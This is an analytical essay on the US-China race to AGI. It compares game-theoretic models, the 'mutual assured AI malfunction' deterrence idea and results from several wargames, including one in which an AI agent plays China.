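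The thresholds of 5 and 10 are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the probability of a lone racer causing a disaster were 0.01 instead of 0.1, restraint would be the best choice for both sides only when D exceeded 100.

If a second racer adds no danger, the probability of disaster is 0.1 whether one country races or both do. Once China is racing, the United States faces the same risk whatever it does and gains a point by racing too, so the game is no longer chicken. It is a prisoner's dilemma when D is below 10. When D is above 10, it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does. With D at 12, a government should show restraint only if it is more than 83 percent sure that its rival will. Fear of disaster is then not enough to prevent a race, because each side also has to trust the other.

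### RAND's models of the race to AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume a fixed cost of this kind. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets B. Each country chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of still arriving first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

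(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a coordination game when c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25 (invented values), accelerating against a slower rival is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 points. The two countries will race if they put the expected cost of disaster below 2. Above 2, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic in this setting, though they accept that the game would change if two racers made a disaster likelier than one.

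The gain from accelerating depends heavily on A − B, the first-mover advantage. Raising B from 2 to 9 cuts the gain from 2 points to 0.25. B is close to A if rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, as in Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's World Seven. The advantage is also smaller if AGI proves hard to turn into power, as Jacob Stokes warns it might in the CNAS report. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about American policy, players' beliefs about this advantage affected how seriously they considered steps that could destabilize relations with China.

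A race also takes place over years, and governments can change course. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is what a country earns per round if both restrain, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the same invented values and c at 1, restraint has to earn at least 0.11 points more per round when p is 0.9, but a full point more when p is 0.5. Restraint is therefore much easier to sustain while AGI seems distant. If forecasters such as Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo are right about 2027, the easiest time for an agreement has already passed.

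Countries can also punish cheating. For example, both might hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and each country can see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend ways for the two governments to verify each other's commitments.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, builds up a series of games between the United States and China, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

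Root then adds "wonder weapons", which could appear suddenly after an AGI breakthrough. The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND's Jim Mitre had warned senators about a decisive weapon of this kind. Root next lets the countries play repeatedly, then gives them the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. In the final game, risks from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology accumulate and threaten both countries. Conditions for cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, appear only at this stage.

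The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition is the textbook solution to a prisoner's dilemma. Players who expect to meet again can punish each other for cheating. But punishment requires a later round, and a wonder weapon could make the current game the final one. A final game has the same effect as raising D in the worked example.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan examines why the United States and China are speeding up AGI development while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Under standard investment theory, an investor facing great uncertainty should wait and learn more before committing. Tan explains the acceleration as a preemption game, in which a player who waits may lose the prize to a rival.

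### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

More information about a rival can also increase the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take. Taking less care makes a team faster but a disaster more likely if it wins. The danger rises with the number of teams, their hostility to each other, and how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities.

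A team that knows its rival is just behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide who wins. It therefore has more reason to take that risk than a team that doesn't know where it stands and can't tell whether the cut would make any difference.

This argument and the case for verification concern different information. Abraham and colleagues want each country to know whether the other is keeping its promise of restraint. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the harm comes from knowing how close the rival is to winning. An ideal inspection would show whether a Chinese data center is following agreed safety rules without revealing how good its best model is. In practice, inspectors checking compliance would probably also learn something about the model's capabilities.

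The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection on the AGI race, takes nearly the opposite view of ambiguity. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which each government has to guess what the other can do, and that a faster and more open race could shorten this period and give both sides similar expectations. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies already cut corners to stay ahead and the consequences will get worse as AI becomes better at hacking and at helping people make biological weapons. Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

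Kreps's argument holds only if the race is fast and open. A government that believes it is in a race has strong reasons to hide its progress, and a fast, secret race would combine the dangers that Kreps and Brundage describe. Brundage's argument depends only on competitive pressure, which already exists, so it is the safer guide to policy.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House volume that restraint is also hard to verify because AI is in an arms control "dead zone". Civilian and military systems often look and work alike, so inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware or watermarks. This would help governments count military systems, but it wouldn't stop a country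 from racing to develop civilian AI and converting it to military use later.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence usually means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, extended the idea to AI development. They argue that no great power can accept a rival's sole possession of superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate. In their view, states will therefore sabotage any rival project that seems about to succeed, and the prospect of sabotage will deter them all from trying.

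Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying data centers.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates MAIM as a prediction from MAIM as a policy to pursue. For the prediction to come true in the case of a leading United States, three things have to happen. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a probability for each:

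| Condition | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

These estimates multiply to about 25 percent. They are personal judgments, and raising each by ten points would give 39 percent, while lowering each by ten would give 15 percent. Even so, Delaney thinks the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right.

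For sabotage to work, the attacker must also detect the threat in time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because a country can increase its computing power a little at a time. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. NATO has never specified exactly which Russian flights it would shoot down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Delaney also expects a rapid acceleration to take months or years, which would give foreign spies time to notice.

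Recent experience supports Mazarr. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, who study AI companies closely, were surprised in 2026 by how fast Anthropic was progressing. A foreign intelligence agency might have better sources, but it would be looking for projects that people were trying to hide. In OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) add that AI might make important discoveries inside a small data center, with almost nothing visible from outside.

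Anyone who wants MAIM to work might therefore prefer less secure laboratories. Delaney lists weaker security among the policies that would follow, since it would let rivals see what was happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But it would also make model weights easier to steal, and a country that can steal the best model has less need to destroy it.

Attribution is a problem for both the victim and the saboteur. According to Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, a large missile strike would be obvious, but a government could hide its part in a cyberattack, an assassination or an act of sabotage. The victim then wouldn't know whom to punish. But covert sabotage deters nobody unless the victim realizes that it happened and why. If engineers blame a ruined training run on a software bug, they will fix the bug and carry on.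 They could also blame China for a real bug.

The attacker also has to be able to reach enough targets. Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this objection. Delaney thinks an attacker could do a lot of damage with less, because developers still concentrate their computing power in a few places. If developers can train a frontier model across many sites, destroying one or two data centers won't delay them by six months.

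Finally, both governments must be able to control escalation. Delaney arranges the possible attacks from mild to severe:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. unattributed sabotage, such as cutting fiber optic cables
3. repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. missile strikes with conventional warheads
5. nuclear strikes on AI sites
6. nuclear explosions high above the country, which would damage electronics across a wide area

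A government could start at the top of this list and work down it, using each step to show its resolve. But data centers also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on AI research as the start of a general war. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is misleading. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas under MAIM each side threatens to attack first. MAIM also requires a rival to stop somewhere along a gradual process that is making it richer and stronger, while nuclear deterrence required only that it refrain from one unmistakable act.

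Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a warning about sabotage than as a source of stability. A government that feared a rival's breakthrough might well try a cyberattack, but the threat of one is much less likely to hold both countries back for years.

### Preventive attack and how to discourage it

Sabotage under MAIM is a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later, rather than a preemptive one, which responds to an attack that seems about to begin. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, on the geopolitical risks of racing to AGI, draws on past power shifts and cases of nuclear proliferation to examine when leaders would order a preventive attack on an AI program. Leaders who can't rule out a catastrophic defeat may feel strong pressure to attack, but they may also hesitate to risk a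 war over a danger that is vague and perhaps distant.

The speed of AI progress also affects whether a country that is behind has reason to attack. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases for a country that is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually as developers add resources, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, attacking may look better than accepting defeat.

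A defender can make an attack less worthwhile by reducing its chance of success. Suppose that a decisive loss in the race would do a country 10 points of harm, and that retaliation for an attack would do it 4 (both figures are invented). If the attack is certain to prevent the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the country thinks its chance of losing is above 40 percent. If the attack has only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold rises to 80 percent. If it has less than a 40 percent chance, attacking is never worthwhile, even for a country that is sure it will lose.

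Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely on this kind of reasoning in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win it or slow it. Mazarr's similar proposal adds a formal promise by both countries not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr admits that trust is too low for promises to be enough, and so also recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening data centers.

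This is a better basis for stability than MAIM because it doesn't require anyone to judge exactly when a rival is about to succeed. But a data center that can survive sabotage is also useful to a country that wants to race for dominance. Delaney lists hardening among the policies for people who would rather see the United States race than accept MAIM. A Chinese planner who saw American data centers moving underground couldn't easily tell which purpose they served. Construction would take years, giving a rival already considering an attack a reason to strike before the work was finished. Resilience would be less threatening if both countries built it at about the same time.

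### Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable?

In the Perry World House collection, Stanford political scientist James Fearon disputes the fear behind both racing and sabotage, that superintelligence would let one country disarm the other. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, in an operation it could never test under real conditions. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements, command systems not connected to any network, and other ways of delivering a weapon. Even a country with far better AI and a much larger economy could not safely invade a nuclear power.

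The arithmetic supports Fearon's argument. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying all of them (0.99¹⁰⁰). But the outcomes may not be independent, because a single flaw in the defender's command system, or a new sensor that works against every submarine, could expose many weapons at once.

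Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, scientists would have made a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

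Magnetic sensing is one way to improve submarine detection. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and sensors that use superconductors can pick up very weak disturbances. Today's superconductors need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, with some promise but no confirmed breakthrough. AI can also help separate a submarine's signal from background noise.

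Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold speed-up to show how badly military planning would cope with it. A laboratory discovery would also have to become a sensor that works in salt water, and then a network that covers a large part of the ocean. Factories and ships would limit the speed of that work. The side hiding its submarines could also use AI to design quieter ones or better decoys. Submarines are therefore probably safe for the next few years, but a navy buying boats to last for decades can't be as confident that they will stay safe.

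If Fearon is right, the first-mover advantage and the incentive to race or attack are both smaller than many people assume. Delaney accepts that nuclear deterrence makes American dominance less likely, but still puts the chance that China will expect American dominance at 70 percent. A country might therefore start a war to prevent a disarming strike that its rival could never have carried out.

### A simulation with dates: the sand table

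*Modeling the Path of Structural Strategic Deterrence* (Meng, 2025) uses a computer simulation to model a different kind of deterrence, in which China stops all exports of rare earths to the United States for ten years. Meng calls the simulation a sand table, the term for a terrain model on which officers plan a battle. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, radars and guidance systems, and Meng puts China's share of refined supply at about 90 percent.

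The simulation has four layers. An export ban cuts off materials, the shortage degrades equipment such as F-35 fighters and AI platforms, and this weakens the armed forces. Meng reports that the American defense industry would suffer a "technological disconnect" in years 3 to 5 and fall behind as a whole in years 8 to 12. China could best exploit the ban in years 4 to 8.

These dates come from the model's inputs. The diagram that sets up the model labels the capability gap "3–5 years" and the wider decline "8–12 years". The search for China's best window covers only years 3 to 12, so it could not have found one in year 2 or year 15.

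The decline itself follows a formula in which each system loses a fixed share of its remaining capability every year, after a delay while stocks run out. Meng chooses the rate of loss. For the F-35 it is 0.38, which Meng says would reduce performance to about 70 percent after six months. If the rate is per year, the formula gives 83 percent after six months, even with no stocks to use up first. The choice of rate largely determines the date:

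| Rate of loss per year | Time until capability falls to 70%, after stocks run out |
| --- | --- |
| 0.38 | 11 months |
| 0.10 | 3.6 years |
| 0.05 | 7.1 years |

The formula also has no term for recovery. Meng estimates that the United States would need five to ten years to build its own refining capacity, so new supplies should start to arrive before the ten-year ban ends. In the simulation, American strength still keeps falling, while China's rises in a straight line to its maximum.

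The cost estimates contain plain errors. Meng multiplies $35–40 billion a year by ten years and gets $3.5–4.0 trillion, when the answer is $350–400 billion. One table puts the annual loss for the F-35 at $20–25 billion and another at $2–2.5 billion.

The United States depends on Chinese rare earths, and a long ban could delay weapons, but the simulation provides no evidence about when those delays would begin. To estimate that, a modeler would need figures for American stockpiles, factories' annual use of each metal, and the opening dates of new refineries. The modeler could then test the same formula by checking whether it gives the right delay for an earlier export restriction.

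## Wargames with human players

Players in a wargame run short of time, misread the other side and argue with one another, unlike the rational governments assumed in game theory.

In an exploratory game, everyone plays the same scenario, and the organizers look for moves and problems they hadn't thought of. If one group responds to a Chinese AI program by offering Beijing a deal, the organizers learn that people might think of this, but not how common it would be or what caused it. In an experimental game, the organizers randomly divide players into groups and change one fact between them. If the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the changed fact is the likely cause. To make the groups' choices comparable, organizers usually have players choose from a fixed list of options, so an experiment is less likely to produce surprises.

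### What players knew about a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two experimental games in early 2023, described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players had each worked in national security for at least ten years. They played Green State, an invented country whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was in a dispute with Green's small ally, Orange State. The organizers used invented countries so that players' opinions of China and other real powers would affect their choices less.

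Players were randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Both groups received the same briefing on the crisis and the military balance, but only one received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple used AI in its armed forces and government. The other group knew that Purple had military AI but not how Purple used it.

The organizers had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so it escalated regardless of what the players did. In the first round, a standoff, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked targets across the region, including Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

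Knowing about Purple's AI had no statistically significant effect on which responses players chose in the first round, how severe those responses were, or how players later rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Players in both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. CSIS concludes that AI will "augment but not fundamentally change strategy."

Second, CSIS expects armed forces to choose targets within the enemy's "battle network", the sensors, communications, computers, decision-makers and weapons that work together in a modern war. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking the systems that support its leaders' decisions, to slow the crisis down. They were wary of hitting data centers, which are often next to power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. Players who didn't know about the AI preferred to destroy weapons. But the difference in targets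 was not statistically significant either, so this finding is based mostly on what players said.

One difference was statistically significant. In the third round, players who didn't know how Purple used AI hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. They hoped a stronger response would make up for what they didn't know and persuade Purple to stop. This result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. Even if the intelligence estimate had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

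The study could also have missed large effects. Suppose that not knowing about a rival's AI doubles the share of players who choose a military strike, from 30 to 60 percent (invented figures). With 14 players in one group and 15 in the other, a standard test would miss this more than half the time. For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change, the share would have to rise from about 20 to 70 percent. The actual chance of detecting an effect was even lower, because players in the same room influenced one another and so were not 29 independent cases.

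The first round showed hints of such an effect. Medium-severity responses made up 60 percent of choices in the group without the estimate and 36 percent in the group with it. Players with the estimate chose the mildest signals more than twice as often as those without it, and assumed that Purple's AI would notice these signals.

The game also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how much AI the rival had. No group faced a Purple State without AI, so the results can't show that AI leaves strategy unchanged. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more players and more levels of AI capability.

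### Confidence and fear in a nuclear crisis

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger experiment, a game with 580 players in 115 teams, to test how people react to a new technology whose effects are uncertain. They held it in locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. The technology was cyberattacks on the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons, not AI, but the results bear on AI because models such as Anthropic's Mythos are good at finding the weaknesses that such attacks exploit.

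Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbor invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Some teams learned that they had a secret way to stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbor had a secret way to stop theirs, some learned both, and some learned neither.

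Schneider and colleagues tested three hypotheses:

- Fear of losing control of its weapons makes a country more likely to use them early.
- Uncertainty about cyberattacks makes a country more cautious.
- Overconfidence in its own cyberattack makes a country more aggressive.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
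| Only we can disable their weapons | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| Only they can disable ours | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |

The first hypothesis mostly failed. Teams that were only vulnerable never used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the vulnerability had held them back, which supports the second hypothesis. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all. But some teams, afraid of losing the ability to retaliate, gave junior commanders the authority to launch or handed the decision to a machine. One team told its commanders to launch if an enemy successfully attacked the command network, even without a nuclear attack, so a hacker could have started a nuclear war.

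The results best supported the third hypothesis. In the second crisis, 82 percent of teams used their cyberattack when only they had one, and 92 percent did when both sides had one. The briefings described the team's own cyberattack and the enemy's in nearly the same uncertain terms, but players trusted theirs more than they feared the enemy's. More than 30 percent of the teams without a cyberattack still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that explicitly planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

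The figures for nuclear use come from very few teams. Only 9 percent of teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. If the four groups were about equal in size, the gap between 41 and 28 percent in the first crisis is about four teams and could be chance. The teams' enthusiasm for cyberattacks is much clearer.

Schneider and colleagues also made the cyberattack more powerful than they think a real one is likely to be, so that if it had no effect on players, they could be sure a weaker one wouldn't either. It did have an effect, so the game doesn't show how boldly leaders would act with a weaker attack. The teams faced no opponent who could strike back, which may have made aggressive plans look safer than they were.

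### Advising a president about AGI

RAND's "Day After" exercises are exploratory. Players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the US president, and discuss a crisis set off by advanced AI. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its researchers have run hundreds of these simulations. RAND's Rich Girven describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness".

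RAND ran the wargame Two Moonshots six times and reported on it in October 2025. American intelligence first tells the players that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion on a program to build AGI within 12 months. The players then hear that a leading American company says its system has passed a threshold that counts as AGI, and that the company wants direct help from the government. In both turns they have to judge a technical claim they can't easily check.

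Players' advice depended largely on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did took destabilizing steps more seriously and wanted an aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about AI safety would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

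Players' definitions of AGI also mattered. A player who thinks of AGI as a sudden leap in power expects to have days or weeks to respond, while one who thinks of it as a very good office worker expects to have much longer. Two officials who define AGI differently could therefore read the same intelligence report and give the president opposite advice.

All six runs used the same scenario, so these results don't prove that beliefs about first-mover advantage cause people to give aggressive advice. Someone who already wants to confront China may find it convenient to believe that the first mover wins. An experiment could test whether the belief affects the advice by telling a random half of the teams that rivals would copy AGI within six months and the other half that copying it would take five years.

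Players in Two Moonshots also wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether a new system gave its owner a durable advantage. They often favored more investment and looser energy rules for AI companies, and suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. Exploratory games are valuable mainly because they produce ideas like these, which RAND can use without knowing how many real officials would agree with them.

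### Forty-three games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race between the United States, China and their technology companies to build AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Usually, two teams play governments and two play companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies, which they can keep secret, and divide their research effort. A facilitator then decides what happens. Near the end, a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

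*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In most games, companies sided with their own governments, and spies stole model weights or research secrets. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players sometimes fought over Taiwan earlier, but this rarely decided the outcome. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the world less stable.

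Players who negotiated only near the end of the game usually failed to find terms that suited both governments, and when they did sign an agreement, one side often cheated in the closing minutes. The best outcomes came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. After years of watching these games, the facilitators became more willing to accept that China might "win" the race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

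Some of these patterns come from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it isn't surprising that governments in the game are usually too slow. It is more informative that they stayed slow even after several turns of unpleasant surprises, which players could have learned from.

The evidence also depends on the three facilitators, who had helped design the game, decided what happened in it, and later identified its recurring patterns from memory. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the stories. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and the five largest events were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

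### Trust in AI advice

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, examined what happens when countries build AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. AI researchers and policy experts played national security advisers in a crisis between four fictional countries. Each round added more AI. Players first decided whether to adopt it, then dealt with a system that combined data from many sensors, one that advised leaders, an attack on the advisory system, and finally a system that helped choose targets.

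Players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. Some said this was because officials have long experience judging how far to believe a human source but no comparable sense of when an algorithm is wrong. Others replied that officials probably overrate human intelligence reports. Some players wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. Some also proposed describing their own AI systems to the enemy as still experimental.

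The AI researchers and policy experts distrusted the AI systems for different reasons. The researchers questioned whether the systems in the scenario were realistic, while the policy experts were uneasy about any system they found hard to understand. The word "explainable" also caused confusion, because researchers used it to mean technical methods built into a model, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer.

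Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of the gap in trust, and suggest that further research do so. The exercise also predates several years of rapid AI progress. Officials who now use AI every day might trust it more, and perhaps too much, a danger that players raised in 2023.

### Congress against an artificial Beijing

On 21 July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise in which a bipartisan group of House members played the US government and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), one aim was to examine what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos.

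The game began in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that in effect cut Taiwan off. The players couldn't tell whether Beijing was applying pressure, starting a blockade or preparing to invade. They had to decide which American networks to protect and whether moving forces toward Taiwan would deter China or make matters worse.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five were newer, such as the AI software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then added the commercial software and services that connect ports with shippers and the military, and in the last move it targeted the data that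 AI planning software relies on. It could delay American forces without doing lasting damage.

These rules favor the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 20 tokens and the defenders place two on every target. An attacker who sees or guesses this can put five on each of four targets and win all four. The game is therefore useful for finding weak points that the defenders overlooked, such as commercial shipping software, but not for estimating how well a real Chinese attack would go.

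Representative Michael McCaul, who led the participating members, concluded that Taiwan was badly prepared for such a fight and argued for a "decisive American lead in the AI race". The exercise offers little support for a race, because Red Kraken succeeded by attacking systems that the players had left undefended. A better American model would help only if someone used it to protect those systems.

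CSIS says the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but CSIS had no Chinese decisions to compare with the agent's. An agent trained on past operations will tend to repeat methods that investigators have already discovered, and China's best operations may have gone undetected. In other games, researchers have compared AI players with human experts, but those experts were not Chinese leaders.

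### Americans playing China

Human players have a similar problem. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Joshua Keating (2026) describes taking part in a Hoover Institution game in the fall of 2025. In the game's scenario, an AI-enabled defensive system drives a crisis over Taiwan out of control. He writes that American congressional staffers and China specialists played the senior Chinese commanders in a Washington conference room.

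Americans who play the Chinese side know Chinese weapons, geography and published doctrine well enough to judge, for example, how long a missile force could keep firing or which ports an attacker would want to close. They know much less about how Xi Jinping weighs the risk of losing a war against the political cost of backing down, or what a Chinese general would dare to tell him. The results of a game that depends on those judgments mostly reflect what Americans believe about China.

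Intelligence Rising's facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Playing Chinese leaders, who are far less familiar to them, is probably harder. The facilitators also noticed that in the games China tended to be more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing AI risks. But 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China (8 were online), so this may only reflect how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

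Designers can build assumptions into a wargame before anyone plays. War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (2025) describes a two-day game at Syracuse University in which 25 international experts planned a Chinese war against Taiwan. American designers usually have China attack US forces first, because they want the game to include a war between the two countries and an American president might otherwise hesitate to start one. The Syracuse players saw that Beijing could exploit this hesitation. In the plan they found most plausible, China began with precision strikes on Taiwan's military infrastructure, according to the article.

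How the war opens changes what AI would be used for. The speed of targeting software matters a great deal if American bases come under attack in the first hour, but AI that shapes what American leaders and voters believe might matter more if Washington spends the first week deciding whether to fight. A designer who starts every game with an attack on American bases will never see the second case. The Syracuse players weren't Chinese planners, so their plan doesn't show what China would do, only that the usual opening is a choice designers make.

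The two experiments avoid the problem because nobody plays the rival. They study how people respond to a fixed threat. Most of the participants were American (71 percent in the cyber game), and Schneider and colleagues leave the effect of culture to future research. The results are therefore better evidence about American behavior in a crisis than about Chinese behavior.

### Games with Chinese players

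The PLA has computer wargames, but outsiders rarely see the results. The closest public substitute is "Track 2" diplomacy, in which experts with close ties to their governments meet unofficially. Brookings (2025) reported holding 11 rounds of such talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security since October 2019. These were dialogues rather than wargames, though some Track 2 meetings include role-play.

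DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exercise in which Americans and Chinese played "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". In the scenario, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The government responsible blames an algorithm's mistake, but the players quickly realized that nobody would believe it. A former senior US official who took part called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles. The group then worked on standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

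This supports Xiao Qian's worry that one government could mistake a malfunction for an attack, and it comes from an exercise that included Chinese experts. But the account comes from one anonymous American official, and the Chinese participants may remember the exercise differently. They also knew that Americans were watching. The official assumes that someone at every meeting is there to collect information, so each side has reason to act the way it wants the other to think its country would act. A Chinese player who shows restraint could be revealing how Beijing thinks or trying to reassure Washington.

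Even so, joint games can reveal misunderstandings that American players can't find among themselves. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who attended the talks, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. CSIS recommends unofficial exercises with China on how automated networks could escalate a war, before a crisis over Taiwan makes such exercises impossible.

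### Where the results agree and clash

The experiments and the exploratory games agree most closely that players act more boldly when they are confident of an advantage. In the cyber game, teams with a secret weapon planned bolder attacks, and because the weapon was assigned at random, it probably caused the difference. In RAND's Two Moonshots, players were also bolder when they believed that AGI would bring a lasting advantage. The cyber result makes it more plausible that this belief caused their boldness, though a cyberattack in a nuclear crisis is very different from a race to AGI.

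The weaker side behaved differently in the two games. In Intelligence Rising, the side losing the race often attacked, while in the cyber game, the vulnerable teams were the most restrained. Both results could be right, since a country may accept a temporary weakness but fight to avoid a permanent defeat. The difference could also come from how the games end. Players of Intelligence Rising know that the last turn is near and that they won't have to live with the war they start. An organizer could test this by ending some games at a moment players can't predict.

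Uncertainty was also linked to different behavior in the two experiments, but the results are compatible because players were unsure about different things. In the CSIS game, uncertainty about what a rival's AI could do was associated with harder strikes, while players in the cyber game held back when they were unsure of their own nuclear weapons. If the results did conflict, the cyber game would deserve more weight because it had 20 times as many players.

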